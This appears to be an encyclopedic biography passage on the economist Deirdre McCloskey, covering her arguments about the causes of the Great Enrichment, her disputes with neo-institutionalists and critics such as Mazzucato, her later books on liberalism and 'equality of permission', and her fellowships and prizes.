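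The factor of 100 is harder to check. McCloskey argues, correctly, that ordinary price statistics miss most of the improvement in things like lighting and medicine, but correcting for this requires estimating what antibiotics would have been worth to a family in 1800. Her argument doesn't depend on the larger numbers, because even a tenfold rise is far bigger than the causes she rejects would normally produce.

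### Eliminating the usual causes

McCloskey tested whether each proposed cause was large enough, and whether it was new and peculiar to northwestern Europe. The size test came from her years as a cliometrician. She credits the formula to Arnold Harberger, a colleague at Chicago, who multiplied an activity's share of national income by the percentage improvement in it. If farming is 40 percent of national income and a reform makes half of it 15 percent more productive, national income rises by only 3 percent. McCloskey (2013), in *A Neo-Institutionalism of Measurement, Without Measurement*, recalls finding a similar gain, trivial on the scale of the Great Enrichment, when she measured the enclosure of the open fields in the early 1970s.

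The first explanation is saving. In an illustrative economy, capital earns one third of national income and output rises with the cube root of capital, other things being equal. Doubling every machine and building then raises output by only 26 percent, and raising output tenfold by saving alone would require a thousand times as much capital. Saving is also as old as farming, so it fails the novelty test too.

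In *Nobel 2025*, McCloskey (2025) accepts the objection that inventions need capital, since nobody can use a railway that has not been built. But she counts capital among the many conditions, like having a workforce, that do not create new ways of doing things. Most economists since Solow would agree with her that saving without new technology runs into diminishing returns.

Trade was also old. Big Think quotes a review of *Bourgeois Dignity* by the economist Dalibor Rohac, who notes that merchants had long carried much more across the Indian Ocean than across the Atlantic, yet neither India nor China had an industrial revolution. And if trade merely moves goods to where people value them more, the gains are small by Harberger's formula. But the science writer Matt Ridley thinks trade also lets people specialize, and that specialists invent things. McCloskey's size test does not measure that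 effect.

Empire and slavery fail the novelty test most clearly, because strong countries had robbed weak ones for thousands of years without getting thirty times richer. Plunder also enriches one person at another's expense, so it cannot explain why the world's average income rose. In a 2022 essay, McCloskey argued that Black Americans would have created far more wealth if they had been free. This is a good answer to people who think slavery made America rich, but it does not settle the narrower question of how much slave traders' and planters' profits helped pay for particular British ports and mills.

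Coal is a harder case. Robert Allen, whose steel figures had already created problems for McCloskey's first book, argued in 2009 that trade made London large and rich. Its growth pushed up wages and the price of firewood, which made it worth shipping coal from Northumberland. Britain had expensive workers and cheap energy, so machines that replaced labor with coal became profitable there first. Ridley adds that wood, wind and water ran into diminishing returns, while coal got cheaper as people mined more of it.

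McCloskey replies that politics and ideology explain inventiveness better than natural resources or relative prices do. She likes to quote Alexis de Tocqueville, who saw the confidence of Englishmen and was "in no hurry" to ask whether nature had given them coal.

Her novelty test does not work well against Allen. Coal was old, but his argument rests on a combination of high wages and cheap coal that he thinks only Britain had. A better objection is that a manufacturer gains as much from saving a pound on fuel as from saving a pound on wages, so high wages alone do not determine what he invents. Coal also explains less about what happened later, since Switzerland has hardly any and is one of McCloskey's standard examples of a rich bourgeois country.

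McCloskey has put the most effort into disputing property rights as an explanation of growth. Neo-institutionalists such as Douglass North and Daron Acemoglu explain growth by laws and other rules, and favor property rights above all. North emphasized the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which limited the power of the English Crown. McCloskey, who had read a good deal of legal history in the 1970s, answers that English courts were already enforcing well-developed property and contract law before 1272. China and much of Europe had comparable law, and English law changed little until the 1830s. In a Liberty Fund forum on the trilogy, the economist Donald Boudreaux called it humiliating that he had accepted the institutional account for so long.

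She also points to Chicago, which grew faster than any other city in the world between 1870 and 1900 under an extremely corrupt local government. This example is less convincing because Chicago's businesses could still enforce contracts and keep most of their profits, which is what neo-institutionalists think matters.

### How people talked about trade

Her evidence for the Bourgeois Revaluation comes mostly from language and literature. In a paper for a 2015 conference, she argued that Shakespeare disdained trade and the people who lived by it. In *Bourgeois Equality* she traces how the meaning of "honest" changed. In Shakespeare's time it usually meant honorable in the way a gentleman was. By the eighteenth century it mainly meant telling the truth and dealing fairly, which shopkeepers could do as well as aristocrats. The Dutch word *eerlijk* changed in the same way.

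Writers' attitudes changed too. In George Lillo's play *The London Merchant* (1731), a merchant assures his apprentice that trade does not degrade a gentleman. McCloskey lists more than twenty influential people, from Defoe and Voltaire to Mill and Emerson, who adopted the new way of talking about earning a living. The change reached Holland first and then, from about 1700, England and its American colonies. Her favorite example of the result is Richard Arkwright, a tailor's son from Lancashire who worked as a barber and wigmaker and tinkered with spinning machines. He died in 1792 as Sir Richard, with one of the largest business fortunes in England.

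The evidence shows that some prominent people came to admire merchants, but not how many others agreed with them or how much extra invention their approval produced. In her 2013 comment, McCloskey criticizes another economist, Douglas Allen, for explaining the Industrial Revolution by better measurement without measuring anything. Nearly the same complaint applies to her, because she asks how big every other cause was but has no estimate for dignity. She wrote in the same comment that one can show the language of the economy changing, then added, "Maybe that, too, is wrong."

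The Dutch are a difficulty for McCloskey's argument because they respected merchants before the English did but did not industrialize first. By the end of the seventeenth century they had invented the telescope, the microscope and the pendulum clock. In a Liberty Fund (2014) exchange with the economic historian John Nye, McCloskey used these inventions to show that technical progress does not keep going by itself. Ridley blames the Dutch failure to industrialize first on their endless wars. If he is right, a respected bourgeoisie was not enough, and a country also needed security, size or another of the causes she had ruled out.

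### Why so late, and which came first?

Gregory Clark, an economic historian who credits McCloskey's early work with drawing him into the field, accepts half of her argument. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an October 2010 debate on *Bourgeois Dignity*, he agreed that incentives explain very little about economic growth. English tax lists of 1377–81 show Suffolk villages full of traders and craftsmen, and medieval kings taxed cities lightly, yet these societies hardly grew.

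But Clark did not think a change in opinion could be the explanation. If admiration for merchants was a fashion, he asked, why did it not appear in the previous 10,000 years, and why has it not gone away since? He also doubted that what people admire has much effect on what they do. He pointed out that oil companies easily hire good engineers even though most people worry about fossil fuels. His own theory is that habits such as patience and hard work spread slowly over many centuries because richer families had more surviving children and passed on their behavior and perhaps their genes.

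McCloskey answered in *I Too Was Once a Materialist* (2010) that the revaluation was a happy accident with both material causes, such as London's unusual size when the Stuart kings arrived, and intellectual ones, such as the work of Hume and Smith. She wrote that no sensible person would have bet on England in 1492, or even in 1707.

This is a reasonable account of one event, though an accident that happened once is almost impossible to test. She makes a better reply to Clark in *Bourgeois Dignity: A Revolution in Rhetoric* (2010), the essay that opened the debate. There she points out that growth took off in China after 1978 and in India after 1991, when both countries adopted liberal economic ideas. Neither population can have evolved in so short a time. These cases help her less against the neo-institutionalists, because both governments also changed many rules.

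Ridley objected that McCloskey might have confused a cause with a symptom. He argued that bursts of innovation are common in history, and that tolerance and respect for business are as much products of an innovative society as its source. McCloskey replied in *Humanomics* (2010) that ideas do not always follow material interests. The campaign to abolish slavery, for example, began with a few radical churchmen.

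The dates rule out the simplest version of Ridley's argument. If the English were praising merchants by 1731, the huge growth after 1800 cannot be the reason. Earlier growth could be, since incomes in parts of Europe roughly doubled before the Industrial Revolution and London became a great trading city. McCloskey dismisses a doubling as tiny beside a factor of 30 or 100. The comparison is right, but merchants did not have to become thirty times richer for playwrights to start treating them with respect. Modest growth may have raised merchants' standing, which then encouraged much faster growth. She partly accepts this when she counts London's size among the causes.

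### The dispute with the neo-institutionalists

McCloskey gave her fullest criticism of the school in *Max U versus Humanomics* (2016). She argued that better rules remove waste and bring an economy closer to its existing potential, but cannot produce a hundredfold enrichment. In England, she wrote, "Ethics changed, not laws and procedures." She called her alternative humanomics, an economics that counts language, ethics and persuasion as evidence alongside numbers.

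The journal printed a reply by two economic historians, Avner Greif and Joel Mokyr (2016), titled *Institutions and economic history*. They wrote that comparisons such as North and South Korea show that institutions matter for differences between countries, but conceded that it is much less clear that institutions can explain the telegraph or anesthesia. They called McCloskey's skepticism on that point "well placed."

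Greif and Mokyr objected to McCloskey's treating institutions as written rules. An institution also includes the beliefs and expectations that make people follow a rule, and in Britain these changed while the statutes stayed the same. Parliament hardly altered patent law between 1624 and 1852. But early Stuart kings had used patents to raise money and reward favorites, and the Crown stopped doing so after 1660. The Poor Law of 1601 stayed in force until 1834, while spending on poor relief rose from under 1 percent of national income in the late seventeenth century to about 2 percent a century later. England was then spending seven times as much per head as France. More of the money went to people temporarily out of work, which Greif and Mokyr think made new machinery less likely to start a revolt.

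Greif and Mokyr's other institution was the Republic of Letters, the network of European scholars who published their discoveries in return for reputation. McCloskey doubts that science contributed much to growth before the twentieth century. Greif and Mokyr answer that many of the great engineers and manufacturers knew scientists and learned habits of precision from them, even without a full theory of what they were doing.

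Greif and Mokyr also show that elimination is a risky method, because causes that each fail McCloskey's size test alone could pass it together. They suggest that growth may depend on whichever is weaker, institutions or ideas. Suppose a country scores 10 for institutions and 1 for ideas. Its growth is 1, and improving its institutions to 100 changes nothing. An economist who tested institutions alone would conclude that they do not matter. But if ideas also rise to 10, growth rises to 10, which could not have happened with institutions at 1.

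McCloskey could still answer the example. If British institutions had been good since 1272 and only ideas changed, then ideas made the difference, even though growth needed both. In *Amiable Notes on Our Conversation* (2020), she agrees that institutions "matter" for the Great Enrichment, in the way that rainfall or the arrow of time does. So the disagreement is about whether British institutions changed, and Greif and Mokyr have the better evidence on patents and poor relief.

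McCloskey's rejoinder, *The humanities are scientific* (2015), argues that the neo-institutionalists have not seriously made room for culture, since they ignore work in the humanities on ethics, rhetoric and ideology. A critic in Liberty Fund's *False Dichotomy* (2014) had already objected that neither North nor Greif ever said ethics did not matter. The dispute is partly about words, because if a changed belief among poor-relief officials counts as a changed institution, the claim that institutions matter is close to McCloskey's own. Her real difference with Mokyr is over whose beliefs mattered most. He stresses those of scholars and engineers, while she stresses those of the ordinary people who stopped looking down on trade.

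### The Nobel prizes of 2024 and 2025

The 2024 economics prize went to Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, the best-known living neo-institutionalists. Their most famous paper compares former European colonies. Colonial powers set up institutions to extract wealth where settlers died in large numbers, and institutions that protected property where settlers survived. The countries in the second group are much richer today. Even if this is right, it explains why some countries fell behind others, while McCloskey asks why any country became so rich.

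In her column for the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*, McCloskey called the award a "statist Nobel" and accused Acemoglu of believing that the state is all wise. Reason's *No Prosperity Without Economic and Political Liberty* replied that Acemoglu and Robinson themselves wrote, "You can't engineer prosperity," and that there is no recipe for building good institutions. According to FEE's *A Nobel for Institutions* (2024), she was also angry that Acemoglu had supported what she regarded as attempts to censor Elon Musk in Brazil, which has little to do with the research. Reddy (2025), in *Why Nobelists Fail*, criticized the laureates on other grounds, arguing that settler colonies also benefited from their privileged ties to Europe and that rigid property rights can hold growth back.

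McCloskey liked the following year's prize much better. Half went to Mokyr, for identifying what sustained technological progress requires, and half to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, for their theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new products and firms drive out old ones. McCloskey wrote "Hooray!" and called Mokyr her dear friend. She thought the committee had at last recognized that ideas, not capital, made the modern world. But she asked when economists would see that the ideas themselves came from the liberation of ordinary people. In her 2026 interview she went further and said that history can show that liberty, not science, created the modern world.

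The committee had honored the three men for "having explained innovation-driven economic growth." Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) called them fully deserving but objected to the word "explained," because nobody has fully explained such growth yet.

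## Later books, the Cato chair and honors, 2015–2026

McCloskey became professor emerita at the University of Illinois Chicago in August 2015, the year before the last volume of the trilogy appeared. She argued in the trilogy that liberty made the modern world rich. Since then she has written more for general readers than for economists, and in most of her books she has argued that governments are taking that liberty away.

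McCloskey calls her politics liberalism, in Adam Smith's sense rather than the usual American one. In a 2019 podcast, she defined it as "the theory that there should be no masters," and she counted slave owners, husbands and politicians as masters. She is hard to place on the left or the right because she opposes most regulation of both business and private life. Lately she has preferred the phrase "equality of permission," which she used in the title of a blog post, *Libertarianism Is Equality of Permission* (2026).

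### Life as a footrace

In *Equality of Permission* (2024), McCloskey compares life to a footrace. The journal *Social Research* published the essay in 2025, and the University of Chicago Press published a book with the same title in November 2026.

Socialists, she writes, want everyone to finish the race together. Families can manage this, but in a large society people have little reason to work or invent if they will get the same income whatever they do. Followers of John Stuart Mill want everyone to start together, which she thinks is just as impossible. No payment could give a child born in South Sudan the same start as a child born in France. Compensating everyone for bad luck, poor health and careless parents would cost more than the world's income. The alternative is to hold back the lucky, as in Kurt Vonnegut's story "Harrison Bergeron," where fast runners must carry weights.

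The remaining kind of equality is permission to enter the race. Marshall Field, who came from a working-class family, could open a better department store in Chicago because nobody stopped him, though he was not owed a subsidy. Governments can grant this kind of equality by repealing laws, and can do it "next Tuesday if we wish." McCloskey would start with the draft, the war on drugs and 99 percent of the federal code. In a 2024 podcast, she and the economist Art Carden described how laws against brothels came to restrict boarding houses, which had been a cheap form of housing.

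Her main example is the law that stops Americans from buying prescription drugs abroad. She blames it on the drug companies' roughly 1,500 lobbyists in Washington, and claims that Americans pay at least ten times as much as Canadians or Mexicans. But Canadian prices are low partly because the Canadian government limits what companies can charge for patented drugs. Americans who bought drugs in Canada would benefit from the kind of regulation she opposes.

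McCloskey is right that nobody can give all children an equal start, but few of her opponents are trying to. People who want better clinics for poor children want to narrow a gap, and narrowing it by a tenth may be worth the money. She accepts this reasoning for her own ideal when she writes that Benjamin Franklin and Michael Faraday succeeded because even a partly liberal society offers "at least partial equality of permission." By the same reasoning, partial equality of Mill's kind may be worth having too.

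She also rejects the standard economic case for regulation, which rests on externalities, or effects on other people. She thinks that because people irritate each other all day long, this argument would ultimately justify a state that controls everything. She asks why spillovers should justify compulsory schooling but not compulsory deodorant. But some spillovers are much larger than others, and a government can compare the harm from smog or body odor with the cost of preventing it, just as McCloskey tells statisticians to do with a loss function. Her better argument is that governments seldom make this comparison honestly. She complains that Joseph Stiglitz calls the coercion he proposes mild but offers no evidence that it is mild and no way to keep it so.

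Early notices of *Equality of Permission* were friendly. A Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2026) called it "a very good book." In an endorsement on the publisher's page, Francis Fukuyama described McCloskey's position as "a more austere form of liberalism" than his own. Vásquez (2026), in *McCloskey y la igualdad de permisos*, applied her ideas to Chile, where people complain so much about slow and unpredictable permits that they have a word for the problem, *permisología*. He also reports that she advises anyone who wants to help the poor to help a poor neighbor or cousin. But the people most in need often have neighbors and cousins who are also poor.

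### *Why Liberalism Works* and the Bourgeois Deal

*Why Liberalism Works* (2019) collects short essays from about two decades. On its title page, McCloskey promises a "freer, more equal, prosperous world for all." She considers poverty and tyranny the greatest problems facing humanity and thinks liberalism reduces both. She also thinks liberalism leads to equality, but that a policy of equality does not necessarily lead to liberalism. In a journal article, McCloskey (2019) took her program from Smith's "liberal plan" of equality, liberty and justice, which she reads as social equality, economic liberty and legal justice under a modest government. Mazik, in *BOOK REVIEW*, recommended *Why Liberalism Works* as an antidote to populism and big government.

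McCloskey cares much more about poverty than about the gap between rich and poor, so she often argues with Thomas Piketty, the French economist who wants heavy taxes on large fortunes. Reviewing two of his books in 2022, she called him "a quantitative lawyer," meaning that he rearranges existing wealth without following the consequences further. Piketty's supporters worry that large fortunes buy political power, and McCloskey's own story about drug lobbyists suggests they have a point. Her remedy is to leave governments with fewer favors to sell.

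*Leave Me Alone and I'll Make You Rich* (2020), written with Carden, is a short popular version of the trilogy. The title summarizes what they call the Bourgeois Deal, in which an entrepreneur asks the public to let her try an idea and keep the profit for a while. Competitors then copy her, prices fall, and most of the benefit goes to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations. The deal is therefore very good for the public on average, but it can be bad for a weaver who loses his living to a power loom and dies before cheap cloth makes his grandchildren better off.

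### The argument with Mariana Mazzucato

In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi used the trilogy's argument to criticize industrial policy. Mingardi is a historian of political thought in Milan and runs the Istituto Bruno Leoni, a free-market think tank. They were arguing against Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, who published a pamphlet on the "entrepreneurial state" in 2011 and expanded it into a book in 2013.

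Mazzucato argues that companies get the credit for technologies even when governments paid for the riskiest stages of development. The iPhone depends on the internet, satellite navigation and touchscreens, all of which drew on publicly funded research. Private investors mostly arrived later, when success was more likely. She concludes that governments should steer innovation toward public goals and that taxpayers should get a share of the profits.

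McCloskey and Mingardi replied that the modern economy came from the change in European rhetoric, which they date to 1517–1789, not from state direction. Mingardi (2015) had already argued in a long article, *Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, that Mazzucato mistakes unintended consequences for intended ones and leaves consumers out of her account. The Pentagon, for example, funded the internet's forerunner so that researchers could share computers, and had no plan for online shopping. The IMF's *Taking on the critics* (2020) quotes another critic, Arthur Diamond, who thinks officials lack the detailed knowledge to follow hunches as entrepreneurs do. An article published by the American Institute for Economic Research gives Concorde as an example of deliberate government innovation. The British and French governments paid for the supersonic airliner, but hardly any airline wanted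 it.

Mingardi's criticism weakens Mazzucato's claim that governments can steer innovation, but it hardly affects her claim that they should pay for research. Even if the Pentagon got the internet by accident, its money was well spent. The history of Europe before 1789 doesn't settle whether governments should fund research either, because inventors then seldom needed laboratories. But Mazzucato relies heavily on successes, and nobody can tell whether public investment pays off without also counting failures such as Concorde.

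McCloskey did not always keep to the ethics of speech she had recommended in the 1990s, including a rule against sneering. A draft passage in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2020) accuses Mazzucato of offering people "magical thinking, mythical certitude, free lunches all around." Mingardi explained on Econlib why he and McCloskey had spent so much time on Mazzucato, citing Milton Friedman's remark that people are so biased against capitalism that it needs a five-to-one advantage to survive. Mingardi thought the real advantage was closer to thirty to one.

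### Humanomics

McCloskey returned to economic method in *Bettering Humanomics* (2021) and *Beyond Positivism, Behaviorism, and Neo-Institutionalism in Economics* (2022). She took the word "humanomics" from the experimental economist Bart Wilson, and in her *Formal Biography* she emphasizes language.

An ordinary economic analysis of a car dealership would cover the price of the cars, the rent and the wages, and would treat the sales staff's talk as passing on information. McCloskey thinks much of the work is changing people's minds. In 1995, she and Arjo Klamer estimated that persuasion accounts for about a quarter of American national income, counting all of the work in some occupations, such as law, and part of the work in others.

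The fractions were guesses, and economists already had theories of advertising and bargaining. Laboratory experiments give her better support. In standard game theory, promises that are free to make and that nobody can enforce should not change what selfish players do. Yet when Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues had people share a common resource in the early 1990s, groups did much better once they could talk, even though nobody could enforce their agreements. But Ostrom's team used game theory and statistics to show this, so economists may be able to study language without giving up as much of their usual method as McCloskey wants.

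The 2022 book continues her dispute with the neo-institutionalists. In a 2021 interview about it, she accused them of picking a necessary condition for growth that they happen to like, such as the rule of law, and treating it as sufficient. Her logic is sound, but it applies to liberty too. She has to show both that growth would have failed without liberty and that liberty was enough to cause the Great Enrichment.

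### The Cato chair and recent writing

The Cato Institute named McCloskey to its Isaiah Berlin Chair in Liberal Thought in 2022. *Deirdre McCloskey Named Distinguished Scholar* (2022) announced the appointment in the May/June issue of Cato's newsletter, though her own biography dates the post from 2023. Robert A. Levy, who chaired Cato's board for many years, funded the position. She planned to spend about two months a year at the institute. During her first stay, in March 2022, she lectured to interns on statistics and economic history and discussed the future of Western liberalism with the conservative writer Jonah Goldberg.

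Edward Crane founded the Cato Institute in the 1970s with the businessman Charles Koch and the economist Murray Rothbard. Cato's magazine *Free Society* (2026) dedicated an issue to Crane after his death. The institute's scholars argue for free trade, lower taxes and civil liberties. McCloskey had already worked with similar organizations, as a fellow of the Mercatus Center's Hayek Program from 2016 and a visiting scholar at the Charles Koch Institute in 2017.

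McCloskey's Cato chair is named for Isaiah Berlin. In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), he distinguished between being free from interference by others and being free to be one's own master, and warned that dictators had abused the second idea. Equality of permission belongs to the first kind. But Berlin also thought that liberty conflicts with other values, including equality and justice, and that governments sometimes have to limit liberty to protect those values. McCloskey would give governments much less room to do so.

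In 2022 she also ran for Illinois comptroller as a Libertarian and lost to the Democratic incumbent, Susana Mendoza.

*Liberdade* (2025) collects about 100 of her weekly columns for *Folha de São Paulo*, each roughly 400 words long. She argues that Brazil and its neighbors can catch up with richer countries by letting people start businesses and try things without asking the state. She had similarly written in the preface to the Korean edition of *Why Liberalism Works* that education without freedom produces "better slaves, not better entrepreneurs."

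McCloskey and Carden wrote a second book together, *No One's in Charge*, for the 250th anniversary of Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. It explains Smith's "obvious and simple system of natural liberty" with modern cases such as baseball cards, supermarkets, ridesharing and immigration. Cato's page gives the publication date as 1 December 2026, while Simon & Schuster, the distributor, gives 8 December.

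### Fellowships, prizes and honorary degrees

McCloskey received all her best-known research fellowships while turning her article on rhetoric into a book. She won a Guggenheim Fellowship in 1983, spent 1983–84 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and received a fellowship in 1984 from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that seldom supports economists.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Cliometric Society both made her a fellow in 2012, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her in 2021. She opens her essay on the footrace with the academy's motto, "Under liberty they flourish."

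McCloskey's earliest book prize was Harvard's David A. Wells Prize. Her CV dates it to 1970 but lists it under her book on iron and steel, which came out in 1973. She finished her doctorate in 1970, so Harvard probably gave the prize to the dissertation and published the book later. *Bourgeois Dignity* won the business and economics category at the Sharjah International Book Fair in 2011.

McCloskey lists nine honors under honorary doctorates, from Gothenburg in 2007 to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in 2017. Counts can differ because one of them, from the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile, is an honorary membership. The other eight are degrees, four of them from 2012, including one from Copenhagen Business School in the history of capitalism. Her list of publications stops in February 2018, and the honors on the same page stop in 2017.

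Free-market organizations have given her most of her other awards.

| Year | Award | Given by | Given for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Annual Award | Liberální institut, Czech Republic | Spreading liberal thought |
| 2013 | Julian Simon Prize | Competitive Enterprise Institute, Washington | Work in the tradition of Simon, who saw human ingenuity as the ultimate resource |
| 2014 | Hayek Lifetime Achievement Award | Hayek Institut, Vienna | Her career |
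| 2015 | Adam Smith Prize | Association of Private Enterprise Education | Contributions to free-market ideas |
| 2016 | Bruno Leoni Prize | Istituto Bruno Leoni, Italy | Contributions to ideas of liberty |
| 2017 | Hayek Book Prize ($50,000) | Manhattan Institute, New York | *Bourgeois Equality*, as the best recent book on Hayekian themes |
| 2026 | Juan de Mariana Prize | Instituto Juan de Mariana, Spain | An exemplary career in defense of liberty |

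The Juan de Mariana Prize had earlier gone to the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa and to Javier Milei, the president of Argentina. Folguera (2026), in *Deirdre McCloskey, Premio Juan de Mariana*, describes the Bourgeois Era trilogy as McCloskey's main contribution. The institute arranged to present the prize at a dinner in Madrid on 12 June, at the end of her week of teaching at the Madrid campus of the Universidad Francisco Marroquín. The Guatemalan university had given her an honorary doctorate in 2012.
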